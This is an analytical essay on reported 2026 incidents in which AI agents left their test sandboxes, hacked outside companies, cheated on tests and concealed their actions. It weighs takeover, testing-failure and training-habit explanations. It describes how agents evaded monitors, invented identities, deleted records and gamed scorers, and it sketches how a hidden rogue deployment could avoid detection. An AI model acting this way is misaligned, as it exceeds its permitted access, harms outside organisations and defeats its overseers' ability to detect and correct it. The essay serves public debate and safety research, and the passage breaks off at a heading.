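Much less is public about the other developers' cases. Meta confirmed its case on 5 August, and the details come mostly from statements to journalists. In a CNN report quoted by Willison (2026), a spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" that gave one of Meta's models internet access during a test. The model then exploited a security flaw in another company's systems. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) notes that Meta did not say which model was involved. The name Muse Spark 1.1 comes from The Information, which also reported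 changes to the victim's internal systems.

Those reported changes would make the case more serious than a break-in alone, but Meta's brief public statements leave unclear what the model altered. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full account.

Irregular played down the incident in a statement to Reuters, quoted in The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*. The firm called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed, and said there had been no sandbox escape or sophisticated attack. That may well be true, but a company can lose data just as easily to a simple attack.

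Google's cases date from May. The fictional target in Gemini's test shared its name with a real company, as in the Opus 4.7 incident. Sabin reports that Gemini got into one system by guessing passwords and into two others with credentials it found in a public repository. It stopped when it identified the companies as real. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the model took no information from them.

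If these reports are accurate, Gemini did what Opus 4.7 failed to do in four runs under very similar conditions. The comparison is uncertain because Anthropic has described its models' reasoning at length, while Google's public account comes from a newspaper report and a short statement. In that statement, Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said her team had contacted the affected organisations and worked with Irregular on changes to its tests.

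Google had known about the break-ins since the end of July. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that the company did not think they required public disclosure. By the time Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had made similar admissions.

The escape of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the milder cases. DealStreetAsia's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment* reports that Frontier Security, a research firm, announced on 6 August that the model had got out of a testing environment developed by AISI. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), attributes the escape to a configuration flaw and records no direct harm.

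Once online, Kimi K3 copied the test's answer key from GitHub and read the solution, according to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). It cheated but did not hack anyone, and without the open route to the internet, the cheating would have had no consequences outside the test. But Moonshot has released the model's weights, and Insurance Journal (2026) notes that developers can download, alter and run it freely. Moonshot could not cut off access to copies that other people already have, as OpenAI could with its research model after the Hugging Face attack.

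A similar lapse occurred earlier at Xbow, a company whose AI agents look for security holes in systems with their owners' permission. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that in about December 2025, Xbow forgot to switch on its safety guardrails during a laboratory test. Its agent broke into a system, stole credentials and used them to map the target's workspace on Slack, an office messaging service. Xbow did not discuss this publicly until July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure.

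### How the cases compare

The table sets these cases beside the attack on Hugging Face. "Not reported" means that the public accounts leave the point open.

| Case | Way out | Agents | Concealment | Harm | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Broke out through an unknown software flaw | About 700 joined the attack | Some altered their own records; some copied data encrypted | Live servers compromised, private code and datasets copied | Hugging Face, within days |
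| Anthropic, January–July | Connection left open by mistake | One in each of seven runs | None found | User data taken and records deleted at one company; malicious package ran on 15 systems; other break-ins | Anthropic, up to seven months later |
| AISI, 25–28 July | Access granted on purpose | Agents in ten runs, some reusing others' accounts | Invented identities, edited activity | None found | AISI's security team, within three days |
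| Google, May | Connection left open by mistake | Not reported | Not reported | Break-ins at three companies; reportedly no data taken | Not reported; Google learned in late July |
| Meta, disclosed August | Connection left open by mistake | Not reported | Not reported | Break-in; internal systems reportedly changed | Not reported |
| Moonshot, disclosed August | Configuration flaw | Not reported | Not reported | None | Frontier Security |

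How hard it was for a model to escape its test environment is a poor guide to the harm that followed. OpenAI's agents needed a previously unknown flaw to leave their sandboxes, but the only customer assets they accessed at Hugging Face were five datasets of solutions to security tests, according to a Hugging Face report quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Opus 4.7 needed no special skill to leave its test environment and little to get into a real company's systems, where it deleted records.

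Agents worked together only where they had somewhere to leave things for one another. OpenAI's agents used the internal software store and those in the UK test used GitHub, while Claude worked alone in all seven of Anthropic's runs. OpenAI had trained its research model to work well with other agents, and that alone might have explained the message board. This explanation is less complete because an agent in the UK test, built on another company's model, also invited others to join it.

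Mythos 5 invented people and disguised its activity in the UK test, but Anthropic found no attempt by the model to hide what it did in the PyPI incident. One plausible reason is that it had to get past a human reviewer in the UK test, whereas it could upload a package to PyPI without anyone's approval. If so, a model's openness in one test is weak evidence of how it would behave in another.

Most of the victims did not notice the break-ins, and the discoveries depended heavily on Hugging Face, which did. Its account of its intruder came first, followed by OpenAI's admission and Anthropic's search, and on 27 July Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. Irregular says the relevant developers received notice in late July, which is also when Google learned about break-ins from May. AISI's alert on 28 July, however, came from its own monitoring. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, the companies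 that Claude and Gemini broke into might have found out much later.

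## The view that the danger is real and near

Many of the people who build or study AI agents see the 2026 incidents as a sign of worse to come. Put as an argument, their case looks like this:

1. AI agents have already acted against real outside systems at several organisations.
2. The agents were able to do this, and willing to, while pursuing ordinary tasks that people had set them.
3. This ability is growing, and more developers will soon have models with it.
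4. Companies are running more agents, for longer, with access to more systems.
5. So worse cases are likely within a few years, unless something changes.

### The evidence for the premises

Similar incidents had happened before those that became public from July onwards. In May, METR published a study of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents left their sandboxes, and others invented results or tried to hide what they had done. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. On 20 July, the day before it admitted to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI revealed that it had shut down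 another internal model that had escaped its sandbox.

This supports the first premise, with some reservations. METR's count includes misbehaviour much milder than a break-in. The Anthropic, Google and Meta cases also share a contractor, so they are not independent.

The second premise's claim about ability is hard to dispute, since OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in two companies' software. People disagree more about its claim of willingness, because some of the models may have thought their targets were part of the exercise.

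On the third premise, OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to match its own soon. It also says the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. A rival would therefore not need to build a model much larger than those already on sale.

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which documented the 44 cases, METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to remove. METR expected that to change substantially within months. The July attack partly confirmed this. On the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, host Dwarkesh Patel cites Hugging Face's finding that the agents had built a self-restarting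 presence on 11 of its machines. Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild one of its main server clusters.

The fourth premise rests partly on how much work companies now give to agents. Anthropic reported in June that Claude was writing the large majority of new code in the company's codebase, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Some evidence also suggests that longer runs are riskier. OpenAI found that most of the agents behind the July attack used an extremely large amount of reasoning, and that some tried riskier strategies the longer they reasoned. But many of those agents had impossible tasks, so it is unclear whether long runs of ordinary work have the same effect.

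### OpenAI, the UK institute and Ajeya Cotra

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. OpenAI's point is that, without proper safeguards, highly capable agents can now get around technical controls, work together through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that no human directed. This claim is narrower than the full argument, because it leaves open whether proper safeguards would be enough.

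AISI saw "a direction of travel that warrants immediate attention" in its own incident. It warned that harm could come from capable agents that go beyond their instructions while working inside a laboratory or with privileged access, as well as from people who misuse publicly available models.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR staff members who investigated the attack with Greenblatt, goes further. In a post quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, she wrote that the attack felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing it with the reward hacks known six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test so that its program passed. She judged how far agents had moved since then in their numbers, cooperation, deceptiveness and the ambition of their unwanted goals, and was not estimating the probability of takeover. There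 is no agreed scale for this, so the figure is best read as a sign of how alarmed a well-informed investigator was.

Cotra thinks another jump of the same size could lead agents to set up a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company. On the podcast she said this might already be possible, and was "quite likely" to be within six months unless security improved dramatically. She thinks it may take little extra ability. The July agents worked hard to fool an automated scorer. If they had been trying to avoid detection by people instead, they could have used similar skills to read staff messages for signs of alarm, keep their traffic low and tamper with monitoring tools.

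A foothold of 100 to 10,000 agents could then grow. The agents might recruit each new model as the company finished it, or corrupt its training data, while staff handed more and more of their work to AI. Staff might miss the signs because AI agents make so many ordinary mistakes that a deliberate one would not stand out. Patel, who then expected superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) in perhaps five to ten years, still found this alarming. On timing, Cotra answered that a hidden deployment could wait.

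### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories, who later numbered 1,386, include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces the full text. The signatories warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace AI development. Nolan points out that they do not ask any company to slow down now.

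The letter does not mention escapes, and people signed it for different reasons. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI argued that the work was urgent because many experts thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, was plausible within two years. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it was negligent not to have a plan. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the letter is too mild, complained that its phrase "emerging risks" could mean either today's sandbox failures or the end of humanity.

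The signatures therefore show that many insiders worry about the pace of progress, but not how many expect an escape to cause grave damage by 2029. On the day of publication, the signers made up only about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's, according to a count reproduced by thezvi that used staff numbers from LinkedIn.

### From possible to likely

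We can't infer how often something will happen from proof that it can. AISI acknowledged that it had seen a few events under very specific conditions and could not say how likely they were elsewhere. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The review found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe.

People who expect worse can reply that even a very low rate matters if companies run enough agents. At the rate in Anthropic's first review, a million similar runs would produce about 43 cases. But Claude got out only because of an open connection, which testers can close. So running more agents makes serious cases more likely only if companies add agents and access faster than they fix their mistakes.

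### From a breach to a disaster

The step from a contained breach to grave damage is the weakest part of the argument. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) warns of greater risks to utilities, financial firms and hospitals. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, makes a similar point in *'Warning shots' for AI* but accepts that nobody knows what such a swarm would do to a bank or a hospital. The organisation thinks loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. It has ranked this as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, so the incidents strengthened a view it already held.

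These warnings are right that the damage depends on the target, but they do not show that agents would attack a hospital. In July the agents went where they thought they could learn about their test, and a hospital would not have helped them do that. Agents could still reach a hospital by accident, as when Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the wrong company.

Cotra's scenario requires several things to go wrong in turn, though the agents do not have to stumble on a vulnerable target. They would have to gain a foothold, stay hidden, win over newer models and keep control while the company, and later governments, came to depend on them. Most of the evidence concerns the foothold. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Patel, quoted in Platformer, thought the public evidence was consistent with the agents having set up a lasting deployment there,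 but doubted that they had. No independent investigator has published an account of the episode. The later steps rest on reasoning about what agents could do, and the outage early in July showed that that month's agents were not good at staying hidden.

Some critics dismiss such scenarios as relying on "magic". In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander recalls that sceptics once also called it "magic" for AI companies to get billions of dollars' worth of computing power, which the companies then got by ordinary means. His example is a good reason not to reject a step in a scenario just because it sounds far-fetched, but it isn't evidence that the step will happen.

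The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan accepts much of the argument about ability but draws a different conclusion. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 exchange with Cotra in Asterisk, he said people should assume that every model will be able to escape and copy itself. If weak models spread first, defenders can build up an "immune system" against small versions of the problem. On this view, the 2026 incidents might reduce the long-run danger, because they led several organisations to fix their defences while the harm was still limited.

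Cotra's later remarks on the Dwarkesh Podcast suggest a problem with this. She expects that by the time open models can carry out an attack like the one in July, the leading companies' newest models will be able to do something much worse. Defences built against the weaker models might not work against the newest ones.

### Do the companies gain from sounding dangerous?

Some of the people giving these warnings also sell the models they describe as powerful. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, calling OpenAI's disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington the following week to push for a quick rollout of the company's latest model. Some investors see the talk of a slowdown as regulatory capture, an attempt by the leading companies to get rules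 that protect them from competitors. Platformer, whose columnist is engaged to an Anthropic employee, rejects that complaint.

The main reply is that the disclosures hurt OpenAI. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the company said its response had brought "significant cost and delays to frontier research". According to 80,000 Hours, thirty House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar cited the attack when they announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. OpenAI had also promised to pause development if its models reached a "critical" level of risk, and several outside experts told Fortune that this incident might have reached that level.

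The law did not require OpenAI to disclose the attack, but it may have been under pressure to do so. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement and found the address of one of OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could expect to be named before long. Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, says lobbying by OpenAI and others removed a requirement to report incidents like this one. If so, OpenAI wanted to be able to keep such incidents private, which suggests it did not welcome the publicity.

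The outside evidence is a stronger reply to the charge that companies exaggerate the danger to sell their models. Hugging Face detected the attack before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. Greenblatt and the METR staff then found that it was larger and better organised than OpenAI had first suggested. If OpenAI had exaggerated, they should have found less than it claimed. They did not check OpenAI's technical report, so some of its details rest on the company's word. AISI has no models to sell, and Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that "no lab has a robust solution" to these problems, which is unlikely to help Anthropic sell Claude. Commercial interest is a good reason to be wary of the companies' forecasts, but it gives little reason to doubt the record of what their agents did.

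### What to expect in 2027 and 2028

In a post published on 28 August 2026, Cotra expects the most advanced agents to be able to set up a hidden rogue deployment by roughly the end of February 2027, unless security has improved dramatically. She expects open models to be able to do many of the things that alarmed people in 2026 by about the second half of 2028. Both forecasts are about ability, so someone who blames the incidents on bad tests or bad training could accept them.

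People disagree about what will happen once tests and training are repaired. If bad tests were the main cause, incidents should become rare once testers close stray connections and watch the runs, even as models improve. If the training was at fault, better-trained models should cause fewer incidents, however capable they are. Someone who thinks the danger is near should expect neither repair to keep up with the current pace of development. They would expect serious incidents in 2027 during companies' everyday work, not caused by badly built tests, and probably one in which agents keep their access after staff try to remove them. By 2028, they would expect losses well above those of 2026, including at developers that had reported no incidents before.

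A year without incidents in 2027 would be harder to interpret. Companies have already changed a good deal, as the argument allows, so it could mean that the fixes had worked. It could also mean that agents had become better at hiding, which is why Cotra thinks July's attack "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". Searching inside the companies would be more informative than counting public disclosures. METR tentatively planned to repeat its risk assessment in late 2026, although in the first round it let any company withdraw without the public being told.

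## The view that these were testing failures and the danger is overstated

Many security specialists blame the same incidents on careless companies. OpenAI put skilled hacking agents in a sandbox with a way out, Anthropic and its contractor left a connection open, and almost nobody was watching. Booth (2026), in *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds*, describes security specialists and AI safety researchers as clashing over how to keep AI under control. The sceptics make several arguments, some much stronger than others.

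### The testers told the models to hack

Commenting on AISI's report, the programmer Simon Willison said it was "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets, since the institute had given them internet access and disabled the developers' filters. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Alderson's *The first known runaway AI agent* quotes a test prompt that told the agent to take control of a target server and retrieve the flag, and describes this as "about as adversarial as instructions get".

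The writer Eryk Salvaggio would call the models "off leash" rather than rogue, and says OpenAI gave its agents impossible work and no way to quit. According to Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198.

These facts explain why the agents attacked something, but not why they attacked Hugging Face, which was not part of the task. Salvaggio also quotes an agent's note that weakens his argument, because it shows that the agent knew what the task allowed and went ahead anyway: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

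A few of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on ethical grounds, even with the filters switched off. In May, the agent that attacked OpenAI's internal software service was supposed to be filling in a spreadsheet, and nobody had told it to hack.

The argument does explain why so many of the known cases come from security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also notes that such tests reward persistence in getting around obstacles and that companies run them many thousands of times. The known cases therefore do not show that agents behave this way as often in other work.

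### Different failures under one headline

Other writers share Ciaran Martin's complaint about lumping the incidents together. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, sorts the year's headlines into four stories for school technology offices. Miner traces three to weak points in infrastructure that such offices already manage, and the fourth was a controlled study.

This distinction matters when counting incidents because the cases involving the contractor Irregular are not independent. Their number is also uncertain. Security researchers criticised Irregular's own 14 August account for omitting the total number of times its tests ended in an attack on a real system (Centers, 2026, *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies*).

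Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, noted in Scientific American that agents from several developers took unauthorised routes when those routes looked useful, and he thinks this similarity is important. The models got out in different ways but behaved similarly once they were out. Hobbhahn suspects the problem is stubborn, because the companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to fix it and have not done so.

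Martin blames the lack of monitoring. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. This is hard to argue with, but OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs in June and let the run continue. Monitoring helps only if someone understands the warning signs and is willing to stop the test.

### The harm was small

The known damage from the 2026 incidents was modest, and the agents were often inept. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions, most of which achieved nothing, according to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. Bode's *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired* quotes the Cloud Security Alliance as saying that the agents showed "clumsy behaviours that no human would choose".

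Some sceptics think society learned a useful lesson from an incident that did little damage. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988. A Cornell graduate student released a program meant to measure the size of the network, but a bug made it spread out of control to about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. The shock led Carnegie Mellon University to set up the Computer Emergency Response Team within weeks, although a wider network of such teams took more than a decade to build. The essay recommends building the capacity to respond to rogue agents instead of banning whole categories of experiment.

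The term "normal accident" comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex systems will sometimes fail however well people run them. If Perrow is right, even careful companies will have accidents, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI only had to do the basics. Perrow also thought that society might have to redesign or abandon some technologies for this reason, whereas the essay concludes that the accidents can be worth accepting.

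Small harm in 2026 is also weak evidence that harm will stay small in later years. Recorded Future covers the attack in a series called "AI Hype vs. Reality" but rejects the idea that it was a harmless laboratory accident. Most of the agents' attempts failed, but they needed only a few successes, and in the UK test a careful maintainer had to stop them.

### "Escape", "rogue" and "civilisation"

The fiercest dispute is over how to describe what happened. In late August, Dwarkesh Patel wrote a widely read post describing three successive "secret AI civilizations" at OpenAI. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called it "dangerously misleading", though he accepted that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, agreed with Seth. Salvaggio objects to describing the agents as a crowd, because "1,200 agents" mostly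 means one model run many times.

Mitchell worries that the word "rogue" hides the human decisions that made the incidents possible. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, goes further in an interview published by the AI Now Institute. She thinks talk of autonomy is convenient for OpenAI because it makes the models seem unstoppable and excuses the company for neglecting basic engineering.

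Casey Newton answers in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* that a company can be responsible for its models and still not fully control them. The point about copies is not very reassuring either, because if one model has a bad habit, every copy is likely to have it. Salvaggio himself warns that running 1,000 agents can repeat one mistake 1,000 times.

The sceptics are right to object to the word "rogue" if it means having purposes of its own, because the investigations found no goals beyond the assigned tasks. But it would also be wrong to call the models "obedient". Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* cites Salvatore Stolfo's remark that none of the models "went rogue", then adds that OpenAI's model seems to have recognised the boundary and treated it as an obstacle.

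It is fair to say that OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes, but "escape" can mislead because, as FAI's *On the Loose* (2026) points out, the models' weights stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout. The word fits the UK case poorly, because the testers had provided the internet access. "Out of scope", the term used in Potter's *The OpenAI agents didn’t go rogue. They went out of scope, together*, is perhaps the best alternative because it describes every case without implying a motive.

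The agents used stolen credentials to break into another company's servers, and it is hard to call that anything but hacking. Some sceptics overcorrect by denying this. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, writes that the agents were following a logical pathway to an outside server "rather than 'cheating' or 'hacking'".

### Companies gain from the drama

The crude version of this argument is that the incidents were publicity stunts. Ilia Kolochenko, founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, called Anthropic's disclosure "quite an unimpressive marketing move" in TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?*. Willison thinks the attacks were predictable but rejects the stunt theory, arguing in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026) that its supporters now have to include Hugging Face in the conspiracy.

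The law professor Kate Klonick makes a more careful case in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (2026). She accepts that the attack was real and that nobody staged it, but objects that OpenAI described its own failure in a way that advertised its product. OpenAI also enrolled Hugging Face in a programme that gives selected users access to its models' defensive abilities. Klonick borrows the term "criti-hype" from the historian Lee Vinsel, who uses it for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps to sell them.

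Klonick fears that this framing will lead to the wrong laws. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. She would rather have independent audits of test environments, mandatory incident reports and clear liability for harm to outsiders. The bill would also require companies to report safety incidents, so it is closer to her proposals than she suggests.

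Klonick's argument holds up as a warning about how companies tell these stories, but it is weaker as an account of what happened. Writing on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI published its technical report, she concludes that the models got out because "someone left the door open". The phrase fits the Anthropic cases, disclosed a day after she wrote, much better than OpenAI's. Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, seems closer to the truth in saying that OpenAI turned a major security failure into a publicity opportunity, "but the implications are real".

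### Anthropic's change of mind

For six weeks, one of the companies involved supported the sceptics' view. In its July account, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. Claude had not broken through any barrier, and Anthropic thought it had arguably been reasonable for Claude to treat real systems as simulated, given the false prompt. The newest of the three models stopped after identifying its target as real.

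Anthropic moved away from this view in two steps. On 31 August it still described the incidents as a failure of operational security, but it also faulted the models for reasoning in a way that protected a convenient belief and for being willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

On 9 September Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation because it had trusted Claude's chain of thought too much. A closer study, which included re-running the models with altered evidence, suggested that Claude had been explaining away strong signs that the internet was real. Making those signs clearer hardly changed Claude Mythos 5's actions until the proof was unambiguous. The newest model's decision to stop had been one reason for optimism in July, but it now looked partly like luck.

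Anthropic still believes that the attacks would not have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. But the models can also be at fault, since a more careful model would have stopped the attacks early. The company no longer accepts that securing the test environment makes a careful model unnecessary. In its words, "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail."

The withdrawal weakens some of the commentary from that summer. Writing for the security company Sophos the day after Anthropic's first disclosure, McKerchar accepted in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that the models could not tell a real target from a simulated one. His practical advice holds up better, because the techniques were ordinary and the controls that stop a human intruder would also stop an AI agent.

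### Would ordinary security have been enough?

Khlaaf says that basic engineering "could have perfectly prevented" the attack on Hugging Face. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, writes that a security engineer would see the networked software service shared by all the agents as the basic design error. Web browser designers have dealt with similar problems for decades. They assume that an attacker will eventually escape the sandbox, so they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage.

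Anthropic's new rules for outside testers are mostly of this kind. Tests should run offline by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should check that each task has a solution, watch the agents in real time, and state the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment, which may be false. Testers could have done all of this before July, which is a strong point in the sceptics' favour.

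The argument only partly explains OpenAI's case, because the agents broke through a working barrier soon after the July repairs. Better design would have made this harder, but Horatau's own principle is to expect the sandbox to fail. Once it does, much depends on how the agent behaves. McKerchar accepts this too, and counts a model's own guardrails as one layer of defence.

Clearer instructions also have limits. Schneier notes that testers can now forbid agents to steal the answers, but that nobody can list every unwanted way of reaching a goal. A sandbox is also of little use when the agent's job requires access to real systems. Recorded Future gives the example of a company's agent that is told to "resolve a customer issue" and uses restricted information or someone else's credentials because that is the quickest route.

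The most considered version of the sceptical view takes much of this into account. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In September, they called the incidents "primarily a security story" in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). They think known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that extra money would do more good if spent on control than on trying to give models better aims. But they do not consider control a solved problem, and they expect that controlling more capable agents will require new research.

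Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast hacking ability could improve. The second admission is a problem for their remedy, which relies on companies adopting precautions that several had just neglected. They therefore want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do, along with standards for how companies organise their safety work.

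Two other objections are harder for them to answer. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that companies tightened their test environments quickly over the summer, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not improved as fast as the models. Anthropic found an example in its own tests, where a monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. Schneier objects that good practice at a few American companies does nothing about open models, which anyone can run without safeguards. He considers most attempts at control futile and would put the effort into defence.

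### What the sceptics should expect

If careless testing was the main cause, incidents should nearly disappear from tests that follow rules like Anthropic's, even as models get better at hacking. Any that remain should occur at developers and contractors that skip the precautions. Companies with equally capable models should have very different incident records, depending on how well they isolate and monitor their agents. Serious cases should also remain rare when released models do ordinary work with their safeguards on.

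The sceptics differ on how many more such attacks to expect. Khlaaf's argument implies that a competent company can avoid them altogether. Anyone who regards them as normal accidents should expect more, most of them minor enough to learn from. Kapoor and Narayanan expect dangerous behaviour to be discovered while agents are still bad at hiding what they do and far from causing serious harm, as they think happened in 2026.

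If an AI system escaped from a sandbox that testers had checked beforehand and were watching at the time, that would be strong evidence against the claim that basic precautions are enough. Kapoor and Narayanan could accept one such failure without giving up their view, since they already say that control needs more research. They would find it harder to explain a new kind of incident that did grave damage the first time anyone noticed it.

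## The view that escapes are a symptom of how models are trained

Some researchers are more concerned about how models are trained than about the escapes themselves, because a better sandbox contains an agent without changing what it tries to do. They argue that companies reward models for high scores, and that the models learn to game the test, keep going when they should stop, and treat limits as obstacles. In their view, escapes happen when an agent with these habits is placed in a weak sandbox.

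Paul Christiano gave the starkest version of this worry in November 2026, when he opened the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). Christiano helped pioneer the training of models on human feedback, once led alignment research at OpenAI, and had recently joined the board of its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the US military. He put the risk for the next year at about 10 percent (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026).

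Part of Christiano's reasoning concerns training. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports his worry that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. In a later lecture, quoted by Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he added that models can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), Christiano had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and be safe, so his warning shows that he has changed his mind. His claim about training is narrower and easier to check than his forecast, which is a personal judgement about much more than escapes.

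Others make the same claim about the incidents themselves. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that early language models only predicted text, and that companies gave them goals by adding training in coding, hacking and games. According to the essay, an agent trained this way "wants" to succeed at its current task, repeat the kinds of action that worked before, and gain generally useful abilities. The essay calls the July attack a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing such goals in ways nobody intended. In early August, Willison also began to suspect that training was "key to understanding what went wrong", after learning that the trouble had begun during a training run.

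### From a broken task to a habit

On this view, the problem starts with flawed training tasks. Sometimes an agent can't complete a task as intended because a file is missing or a tool doesn't work. In other cases an honest solution exists, but the scorer can't distinguish it from a cheat. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but says that unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it hard to catch them all in very large training runs.

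An agent that is stuck tries other approaches. Most fail, but over a great many attempts some agent will find a shortcut. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with its own. The agent found a flaw that let it reach the hidden copy. It briefly wondered whether this was allowed, then reasoned, "We just need solve. Fine." It pasted the original code into its answer and received a high score.

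Reinforcement learning then makes whatever the agent did more likely in future. That may strengthen only the particular trick, or the general approach of looking for weak points whenever a task stalls. Another of OpenAI's agents had to set a particular time on a social media post, but the page had no way to do so. The agent searched its surroundings, found that its browser had far too much control over the machine, and used this to change the time. The two tasks had little in common except that probing earned a reward in both, so an agent trained on many tasks like these could learn to probe routinely.

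Anthropic saw a smaller habit spread in this way in February, while training Claude Mythos Preview. Some tasks mentioned a reviewer, and the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention one. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

Finally, the agent carries its habit into a new setting. In July OpenAI was only evaluating its model rather than training it, so a high score could no longer reinforce any behavior. The agents pursued a high score anyway, as one would expect if earlier training had made this a habit.

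### The experiment with 80 flawed tasks

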